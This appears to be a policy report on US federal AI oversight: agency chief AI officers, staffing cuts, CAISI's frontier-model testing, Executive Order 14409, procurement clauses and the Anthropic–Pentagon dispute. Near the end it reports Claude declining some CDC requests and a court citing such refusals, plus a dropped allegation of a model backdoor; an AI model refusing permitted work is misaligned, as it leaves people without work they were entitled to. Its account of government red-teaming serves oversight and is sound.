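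In 2025, 317,000 federal workers left the government. Most of them had nothing to do with AI, and Langevin does not estimate how many did. But there is reason to think that losses among AI staff were heavy. Many of the new hires were still in their probationary period, when they are easier to dismiss. The government also made deep cuts to entire digital teams, including 18F, a group of technologists at the General Services Administration (GSA), and the AI Corps at Homeland Security. Langevin concludes that it is now difficult to tell where the government's AI talent is or how much remains.

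OPM announced a replacement of sorts, the US Tech Force, in December 2025. The program is meant to bring in cohorts of 1,000 technologists for one or two years, with teams of 30 to 40 at most large agencies. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, which is impressive, though expressing interest is only an early step toward being hired.

It also suggests that plenty of people would work for the government despite the pay. But they may not be the people needed for frontier oversight. Langevin notes that the program focuses on people early in their careers, and a one- or two-year term gives them little time to learn how an agency works. Mahmood puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000, about twice the $250,600 maximum for the most senior federal executives. Experienced specialists may also have to sell most of their shares in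 technology companies to take a government job.

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop, meaning having a person check what an AI system does, was "untenable". "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Rojas is not the department's CAIO, and a customs official at the same event favored human review. OMB also still requires human oversight of high-impact uses, whatever an agency's staffing. His remarks are therefore evidence of pressure on one department's staff, not of federal policy.

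Rojas's alternative was to give AI agents as few permissions as possible and monitor them continuously. The department's security staff might learn something relevant to frontier oversight if they do this well, since developers also have to limit and monitor what their agents can do. But the department will have less oversight than before if it does this badly.

### Do mandates use up capacity?

Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center think tank, argues that governments respond to new technology with mandates and constraints when they need more capacity to carry them out. She thinks each new rule leaves skilled staff less time for the work itself.

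She explains this as a "cascade of rigidity". The White House or Congress issues a sensible rule that leaves room for judgment, and each layer of the bureaucracy below turns it into more specific instructions. Officials can expect blame if they allow an exception and something goes wrong, but they are safe if they insist on every step. By the time the rule reaches the people building a system, it leaves them little room for judgment.

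Pahlka's main example is federal computer security law, which offers about 300 controls from which a team should choose the relevant ones. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to implement all of them. This can add months or years to a project and takes time away from testing, which makes the software less secure. She saw the same thing starting to happen with AI when a policymaker told health researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", which are part of basic mathematical analysis.

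Pahlka expects the CAIO to make this worse. Agencies have outsourced so much of their technology that officials ask their vendors what they could use AI for, and then discuss a new contract instead of a new hire. Since the people running programs don't ask for in-house experts, much of the CAIO's work is writing more guidance and being "another gate through which procurements must pass". Pahlka would rather ask agencies what is stopping them from doing their jobs, remove some of those constraints, and hire people who understand both the agency's operations and the technology.

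Some evidence supports her view. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 94 AI requirements with government-wide reach, though some bind only a single agency. GAO also found that by July 2025 agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations it made in 2023. This could mean that agencies had more mandates than they could handle, but it could also mean that they did not consider the recommendations important. After interviewing CAIOs, Wang and colleagues warned of "compliance theater", in which following the rules replaces leadership.

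Pahlka's fear that the safeguards would become "barricades" has held up less well. OMB gave extensions for most of the uses agencies flagged in 2024, so agencies could keep these systems running while they finished the paperwork. The extensions do not show how many new projects the rules discouraged or how much staff time the rules took.

The case for having a CAIO is that skilled people need an institution that supports their work. An engineer who finds a problem with an AI system can do little about it unless someone senior will listen and has some say over what the agency buys. A CAIO and a board under the deputy secretary can provide that. GSA, for instance, has an AI safety team that reviews potentially high-impact uses, according to Langevin. The Labor Department's deputy CAIO later became its CAIO, so at least one agency has offered a path to promotion. And a computer science professor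 might not have joined the Justice Department without a senior post to fill.

I think both sides are right about different agencies. A CAIO with a safety team gives experts useful work, but one who has a second job and no staff mostly adds another approval step. The budget figures suggest the second kind was more common in 2024.

In a proposal for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's agenda, Yusuf Mahmood recommends writing the chief AI officers, their council and the governance boards into law. Most of this network is currently based on OMB's memorandum, and the council will expire in April 2030 unless OMB extends it. Mahmood argues that a statute would make agencies more consistent and protect the network from political turnover.

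However, the CAIO post has already survived one change of president without a statute, while many of the people around it left. A law could require every agency to have an officer, but it would not by itself give that officer any staff. Mahmood also proposes something that would help more with staffing, which is for Congress to let agency heads or CAIOs hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. Pahlka might well approve, since this removes a constraint instead of adding a duty. But Mahmood mainly wants the network to speed up adoption, so such a law could strengthen the CAIO as a promoter of AI more than as a check on it.

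### From agency offices to model testing

A CAIO could be excellent at the job and still be unable to test frontier models. CAIOs ordinarily keep track of systems, advise on spending, read vendors' documents and decide whether a particular use complies with the rules. People who test frontier models design tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability, run them, and judge whether a model that failed could have succeeded with better instructions or tools.

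The closest overlap is in security. The 2024 memorandum told agencies to monitor and defend their systems against attacks that exploit AI-specific weaknesses, and staff who did this would have learned some of what a model tester needs. There is also some overlap in reviewing documents, since someone who has read many impact assessments should be better at spotting a developer's safety plan that sounds good but commits the company to very little. The expertise route is therefore more plausible for judging safety plans and incident reports than for testing models.

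At least one person moved from working on rules for the government's own use of AI to frontier oversight. Conrad Stosz, as director of AI at OMB, led work on the 2024 memorandum. He joined the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, on a temporary assignment in April 2024 and became its permanent head of policy that August, according to MeriTalk. He brought relevant expertise, but the carry-over was limited because he came from the office that wrote the rules rather than an agency that had to follow them, and he took a policy job rather than a testing one. He had also helped shape Executive Order 14110, which covered frontier models as well as the government's own AI, so his work on internal-use rules may not have been what qualified him.

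In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher as CAISI's director, then replaced him with a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Evidence about the other officers' later careers is patchy. Wang and colleagues recorded CAIOs' previous jobs but not their later ones. GovCIO Media mentions a few later jobs, all in agency technology. For example, the housing department's CAIO became chief information officer at the Interior Department. GovCIO Media does not mention anyone moving to CAISI, but its article lists current officers and could easily miss such a move, especially by junior staff. A proper test would require tracking the next jobs of CAIO office staff and of the people hired in the 2023–24 drive.

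Expertise may also be moving the other way, from CAISI to the agencies. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI to write guidance for agencies on how to evaluate AI for their own purposes. Mahmood wants CAISI to also act as a "technical strike team" that lends its specialists to agencies, for instance to solve the security problems that delay their use of AI agents.

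## Who was given the job of testing frontier models in Washington

CAISI was the obvious body to test frontier models for the federal government, and it was the main one doing so until mid-2026. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. It sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies.

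Some agencies were already compiling AI inventories when CAISI opened, but OMB did not require agencies to appoint chief AI officers or adopt safeguards for risky uses until March 2024. Experience with those requirements cannot have led to CAISI's creation, though it could have helped CAISI afterwards.

### NIST's risk framework and the first staff

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress asked for one in 2020. The voluntary guide divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" means testing for risks, and "manage" means acting on the results. The guide is meant for any AI system, from a loan model to a chatbot, and sets no pass mark.

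Executive Order 14110 directed OMB to draw on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for the safeguards on agencies' own AI, and directed NIST to write a companion guide to the framework for generative AI. So if OMB's rules and a frontier developer's safety plan both call for testing, monitoring and a named person in charge, the similarity may come from NIST rather than from one copying the other.

The framework was less help with the hardest part of CAISI's job. A company that follows it will measure its model's risks, but it contains no instructions for checking whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, so CAISI needed people who already knew how to do that.

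In early 2024 the Commerce Department appointed Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in the Biden White House, as director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi, who had led NIST's work on the AI Risk Management Framework. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had run a research team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. Other early leaders came from universities and elsewhere in the administration.

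None of these three had made a career of applying internal-use rules in an agency. Conrad Stosz, who moved to CAISI from OMB, came closest, but his OMB job was in policy. Tabassi's work helped both sides, but it was on standards and came before OMB's safeguards. The careers of the testers below them are harder to trace. If anyone learned to probe chatbots at a benefits agency and took that skill to CAISI, they would probably be in this group.

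### Testing by agreement

CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it has to negotiate access. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

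Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total seems to combine tests done before and after release, and it doesn't show how thorough they were.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons may still be able to answer them, and a thief or a clever user might obtain those answers. An agency following OMB's rules usually tests the product a vendor wants to sell. CAISI got much better access, to a version no vendor would sell, by negotiating with developers instead of buying from them.

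CAISI has done this on a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. At the median pay Mahmood gives for software engineers at AI companies, that would cover about 20 people, with nothing left for computers. Government salaries are lower, so CAISI can afford more staff than this.

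### CAISI loses ground

When the Trump administration renamed the center in June 2025, many people expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. But Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) points out that it kept testing models. It also published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In May 2026 NIST still described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

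CAISI's position was already weakening. Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher chosen as director in April, lasted four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Transformer also reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the three new testing agreements from its website in May without explanation. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

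In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear officials could now alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, and without a permanent director the center is poorly placed to resist pressure.

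### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April, had alarmed officials with its ability to find and exploit software flaws. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), writes that an earlier draft reportedly asked developers to share models up to 90 days before release. The White House pulled that draft on May 21, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The signed order cut the period to 30 days.

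The order gave three bodies 60 days to set up a testing system: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security.

Their first task was to develop classified benchmarks that measure how well a model performs cyber operations, such as breaking into computer systems. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting officials at the White House, CISA and the Pentagon.

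Their second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners. News reports often describe them as coming before the public release, which could be much later.

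The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so they are narrower than CAISI's work. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but useless for hacking could apparently fall below the threshold.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that the order provides no new money and doesn't specify which organizations should do technical work like developing the benchmarks. The order does not mention CAISI, which has staff who do this kind of work.

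*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for government use. If the government adopted it, frontier oversight would use a procedure from the government's own use of technology, although that procedure was for cloud services and not AI.

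### The part left for OMB and the chief AI officers

OMB has two small jobs under the order, neither of which involves testing frontier models. It advises on directives to protect civilian agencies' computer systems, and it had to look for existing grant money for people developing AI that detects software flaws. The table compares each body's role in the order with its role in the internal-use rules.

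| Body | Part in Executive Order 14409 | Place in the internal-use rules |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the benchmarks and framework; decides which models are covered | Exempt from the AI inventory, as an intelligence agency |
| CISA | Helps build the benchmarks and framework; issues directives on protecting civilian systems | Follows OMB's rules, as part of Homeland Security |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmarks and framework; forms a clearinghouse for software flaws | Follows OMB's rules |
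| NIST | Gives advice on the benchmarks and framework | Wrote the risk framework that OMB drew on |
| CAISI | Not mentioned | Helps agencies evaluate AI |
| OMB | Gives advice on protecting civilian systems; looks for grant money | Writes the rules |
| Chief AI officers | Not mentioned | Apply the rules in their agencies |

The NSA has the final say over which models are covered, but it does not have to file an inventory of its own AI. Of the agencies in the table, it therefore fits least well with the view that internal-use rules prepared Washington to test frontier models. The administration presumably chose it for its long experience in computer security.

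CAIOs might still have a role later in the process. The order directs CISA to help agencies get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and CAIOs could well advise on using them. That would be useful, but as customers of the testing system they would not decide whether a model is dangerous.

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on national security uses of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The NSA may learn things from using frontier models that help it test them. But it already had the testing job when Trump signed the memorandum, so these internal-use rules cannot explain why it got the job.

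### Voluntary rules that few people have read

The Commerce Department acted much more forcefully on June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order. It used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from everyone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the government was apparently caught by surprise and fell back on powers not designed for frontier AI. Those powers came from trade law, so rules for the government's own use of AI were not the precedent here either.

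The government later worked with Anthropic on the model's security before it became available again. It also worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The order's framework was probably meant to turn these improvised reviews into a regular process.

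The White House said on August 3 that the framework had been complete by the deadline, but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it. Outsiders had expected to read it because the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies at a meeting about it on August 4.

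Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The unpublished text could also include some role for OMB or the CAIOs, though nothing in the order suggests one.

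### Should CAISI publish its results?

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI keep publishing. Budd (2026) argues that outside researchers and companies build on CAISI's findings, and that developers have come to trust its experts. He also cites CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, an example likely to appeal to this administration. The reports compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about the Chinese models' security flaws, and American companies would lose such warnings if CAISI stopped publishing.

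The security case for secrecy is strongest for cyber tests. A report on how a model broke into a system would help attackers until the system's owners fixed the flaw, and Arnold & Porter notes that attackers with such models could find flaws far faster than defenders can patch them. Developers might aim just below a public threshold, and detailed scores would help foreign spies identify the models most worth stealing. Budd accepts some of this case. He praises the NSA's expertise, acknowledges the risk that adversaries will steal American technology, and asks for publication only "to the extent possible".

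These arguments do not justify stopping all of CAISI's reports. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so a hostile government could test them itself. For American models, CAISI could publish its methods and general findings and leave out details that would help an attacker. Publication would also give some protection against the political interference critics fear, because outside experts could notice conclusions that did not fit the evidence.

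OMB already has a rule like this for AI inventories, and it would suit CAISI's reports well. Carrying it over would have been easy because the same White House was in charge of both policies, but there is no sign that anyone there considered it.

### Two links between frontier testing and agencies' own AI

CAISI does work with the agencies that use AI. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for other agencies. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try and adopt generative AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) explains that CAISI will help GSA and its partner agencies evaluate how well and how securely AI performs in their staff's real work. CAISI and GSA will also produce guidelines for testing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards.

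It makes sense for CAISI to help GSA, but that help applies expertise from frontier testing to the government's own use of AI, rather than the reverse. If rules on internal use had already made agencies good at testing AI, GSA would need less help from CAISI.

Agencies could eventually pass some knowledge back to CAISI. Thousands of civil servants using the same model will run into failures that a laboratory test misses, and CAISI would benefit from hearing about them. NIST's announcement does not describe any arrangement for this. Adding one would take little effort and would probably improve frontier oversight more than adding another field to the inventory.

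The other link is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI has chaired since November 2024. Its members develop tests, assess risks together and try to make models misbehave. The founding members came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

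CAISI gets expertise from other agencies through the TRAINS taskforce. NIST lists the taskforce's subjects, which include nuclear and radiological security, biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and military capabilities. The Energy Department's laboratories know about nuclear weapons because they design them, and biologists at the National Institutes of Health know biology from their own work. Neither group's expertise depends on OMB's requirement that agencies inventory their AI uses. NIST credits the taskforce to a national security memorandum on AI and does not mention OMB's rules.

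The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, a founding member that helps the military adopt AI, is the most likely to bring useful experience from government AI use. Its staff have presumably tested many systems before deployment, and some of that skill should apply to frontier models. But the Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses, so this experience probably comes more from the military's own testing than from the OMB requirements that other agencies follow. NIST does not say how many of the office's staff take part or what they do. If they run many of the tests, the case that using AI prepares the government to oversee frontier developers would be much stronger, but the case that regulating that use does so might not be.

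### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would give CAISI a much bigger job. The bill would establish CAISI in statute and authorize up to $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers, and the Commerce Secretary could hire experts outside the normal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The section that establishes CAISI would expire after three years.

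Bullock notes that the bill would move CAISI out of NIST and make it something like a regulator. It would license private organizations to audit frontier developers, review their audits and refer problems to the attorney general. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days. Violating the transparency and reporting rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

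CAISI would also keep its voluntary testing. When a company shares information with CAISI for research and testing, the bill bars federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the activity it concerns. That should encourage developers to cooperate, but it could put CAISI's staff in an odd position if a voluntary test revealed a serious danger.

Bullock finds that some of the bill's transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The bill would establish CAISI by amending the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which covers AI research and standards, rather than the laws on agencies' own use of AI. Its key terms, such as "catastrophic risk" (a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage), have no counterpart in OMB's categories. The bill deals with agencies'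 own use of AI mainly by having CAISI support it. For example, one of CAISI's 27 listed duties is to produce resources that help agencies evaluate AI.

Bullock's main argument for the bill is that advanced AI may soon require serious federal regulation, and the government should start building the necessary expertise now because nobody can build it in a few months. This resembles the case for internal-use rules, but Bullock wants officials to learn by overseeing frontier developers directly. Bullock also relies on the Commerce Department's existing skill at writing detailed regulations for complex programs, which officials do not practise by following OMB's memoranda.

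Even so, Bullock opposed the draft as written because its preemption clause would, for three years, stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The clause would exempt generally applicable laws and some rules on what happens after deployment. Bullock would accept replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with federal equivalents, but expects courts to read the clause as covering more than those laws. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

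The sponsors wanted comments on the draft, and they turned its section on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the bill on July 23 with four other House members, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

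The new bill seems to give CAISI a less certain place. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a legislative tracking service, an under secretary would license the auditors and receive incident reports, duties the draft gave to CAISI's director. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a firmer legal basis than the export controls used on Fable 5. Preemption would be narrower, covering developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI and set rules for the AI that state governments buy.

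## Federal purchasing rules that reach AI developers

OMB cannot regulate AI companies, but it can tell agencies what terms to require when they buy from one. The company accepts the terms to get the sale, and the agency can end the contract if the company breaks them. Agencies often buy a model through a reseller, which may have to put the same terms in its own contract with the developer. Lawyers call this flow-down. A developer that doesn't sell to the government, even indirectly, isn't bound by these terms.

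Federal purchasing rules come closer to regulating frontier developers than any other rules on the government's own use of AI. If any of those rules taught officials how to get information from a frontier developer, the purchasing rules probably did.

### OMB's three memoranda

There was little time to learn from M-24-18, the earliest of the three. OMB published it in October 2024 and replaced it about six months later, according to a Department of Energy contracting letter (2026). AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarizes it as telling agencies to promote competition, work together and manage the risks of AI that affects rights or safety. These were mainly instructions to agencies, so they would have reached developers only through the terms agencies then put in their contracts.

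The April 2025 replacement memorandum, M-25-22, covers data use, vendor lock-in and realistic testing. Officials learn more from such tests than from a vendor's marketing material, but they learn only whether the product can do their agency's job. A White House fact sheet advertised that the new policy removed "burdensome agency reporting requirements".

OMB asked for much more from developers in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the memorandum known as M-26-04, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies may buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and must request four things from the vendor:

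- the acceptable use policy, which describes what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

If needed, an agency can also ask a vendor to disclose the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and any training done abroad. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with any non-federal government's regulations, which, read literally, would include California's. If a vendor breaks the terms and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract.

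Officials have few ways to verify these documents. Vendors run their own bias tests, and Vought does not require agencies to repeat them. He also concedes that an agency buying through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. He advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. This is reasonable because most agencies would protect such data poorly.

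The memorandum does not specifically address weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. But a developer's system card may well cover them, so an official checking it for political bias could incidentally learn something useful about bioweapons tests. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The General Services Administration's clause

GSA has since written a standard clause for contracts involving large language models. The first draft, in March 2026, would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA removed that licence from the clause in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

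The June draft's duties would still apply throughout the supply chain, including to developers that had not signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

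GSA narrowed the clause again and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19, 2026. It now covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the terms that matter most for oversight. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails, increases its bias or makes its outputs less truthful. The government may run automated tests on the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley.

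The right to test improves on M-26-04 because officials no longer have to rely on the vendor's claims. But it applies to products the government has already bought, so it doesn't replace pre-deployment evaluation. Few contracting officers know how to test a model, so GSA's agreement with CAISI should help with the testing.

The seven-day notice is harder to enforce. The developer decides whether a change is "material", and an agency could challenge that decision only if it had run the same tests on the earlier version and the new one. Agencies that did this routinely would learn a lot about how models change between releases.

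Officials could use the tests for political ends. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepts that the government should test models for bias, but objects that "unsolicited ideological content", which it may also test for, could mean almost anything. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves officials less room to pressure vendors than the drafts did, but still some.

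### The June 2026 national security directive

M-26-04 does not bind agencies when they buy AI for national security systems. President Trump set the policy for those systems in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed three days after his order on testing frontier models. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year.

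These terms mainly address whether the military can rely on a system, and only partly whether the system is safe. Requiring approval for updates has some safety value because an unapproved update could be dangerous, but it could also delay a developer trying to fix a dangerous flaw.

Engineers can check whether a vendor has a working connection to a model running on a classified network. They would find it much harder to establish what the developer trained the model to refuse, because nobody can try every request.

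The directive also gave the Defense Department, the NSA and the intelligence director 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. This may be the best opportunity in the federal rules to apply purchasing work to the oversight of developers, because the NSA's director also decides which models count as covered frontier models. Outsiders may never find out if the agency uses its methods this way, since the directive calls for publication only "where appropriate".

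The directive tells officials to make the governance policy for national security systems as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, OMB's memorandum on agencies' AI use. Both the policy and the memorandum cover the government's own use of AI, and making them consistent puts no new duty on developers.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the directive for giving only "lip service" to civil liberties. The directive does prohibit unlawful surveillance, but agencies will mostly ask their own lawyers whether a use is lawful. A dispute over whether suppliers may add their own limits had begun months earlier.

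### Anthropic's two limits

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The department also awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

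Anthropic's usage policy for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The policy was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic also could not directly see how the military used the model.

In fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

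On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed within a week.

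Each side had a serious argument. On one side, elected officials are accountable for military decisions and a company is not, so a commander should not have to wonder whether a supplier will object mid-operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, stresses this "operational uncertainty". On the other side, a developer usually knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. A manufacturer that warned the army not to use a vehicle on ice would be doing its job. That comparison fits the surveillance limit less well, because the limit was partly a moral objection.

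### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and lacked a reasonable basis for the designation under the statute before her.

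The government's evidence was weak. Its entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They had first argued that Anthropic had a backdoor into its deployed models, but eventually no one disputed that there was none. They then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only their distrust of the company. Judge Lin accepted that the department could choose another vendor, but she objected to the much broader punishment.

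The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reached the opposite result on September 25, in a 2-1 decision under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for excluding Claude from the department's supply chain. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from performing some government tasks, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Katsas held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions.

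The courts drew different conclusions from Claude's refusal to do some tasks. Judge Lin described a 2025 incident when Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Lin did not treat this as evidence of sabotage. Katsas considered refusals part of the evidence that the department could not be sure Claude would do what it needed.

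On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

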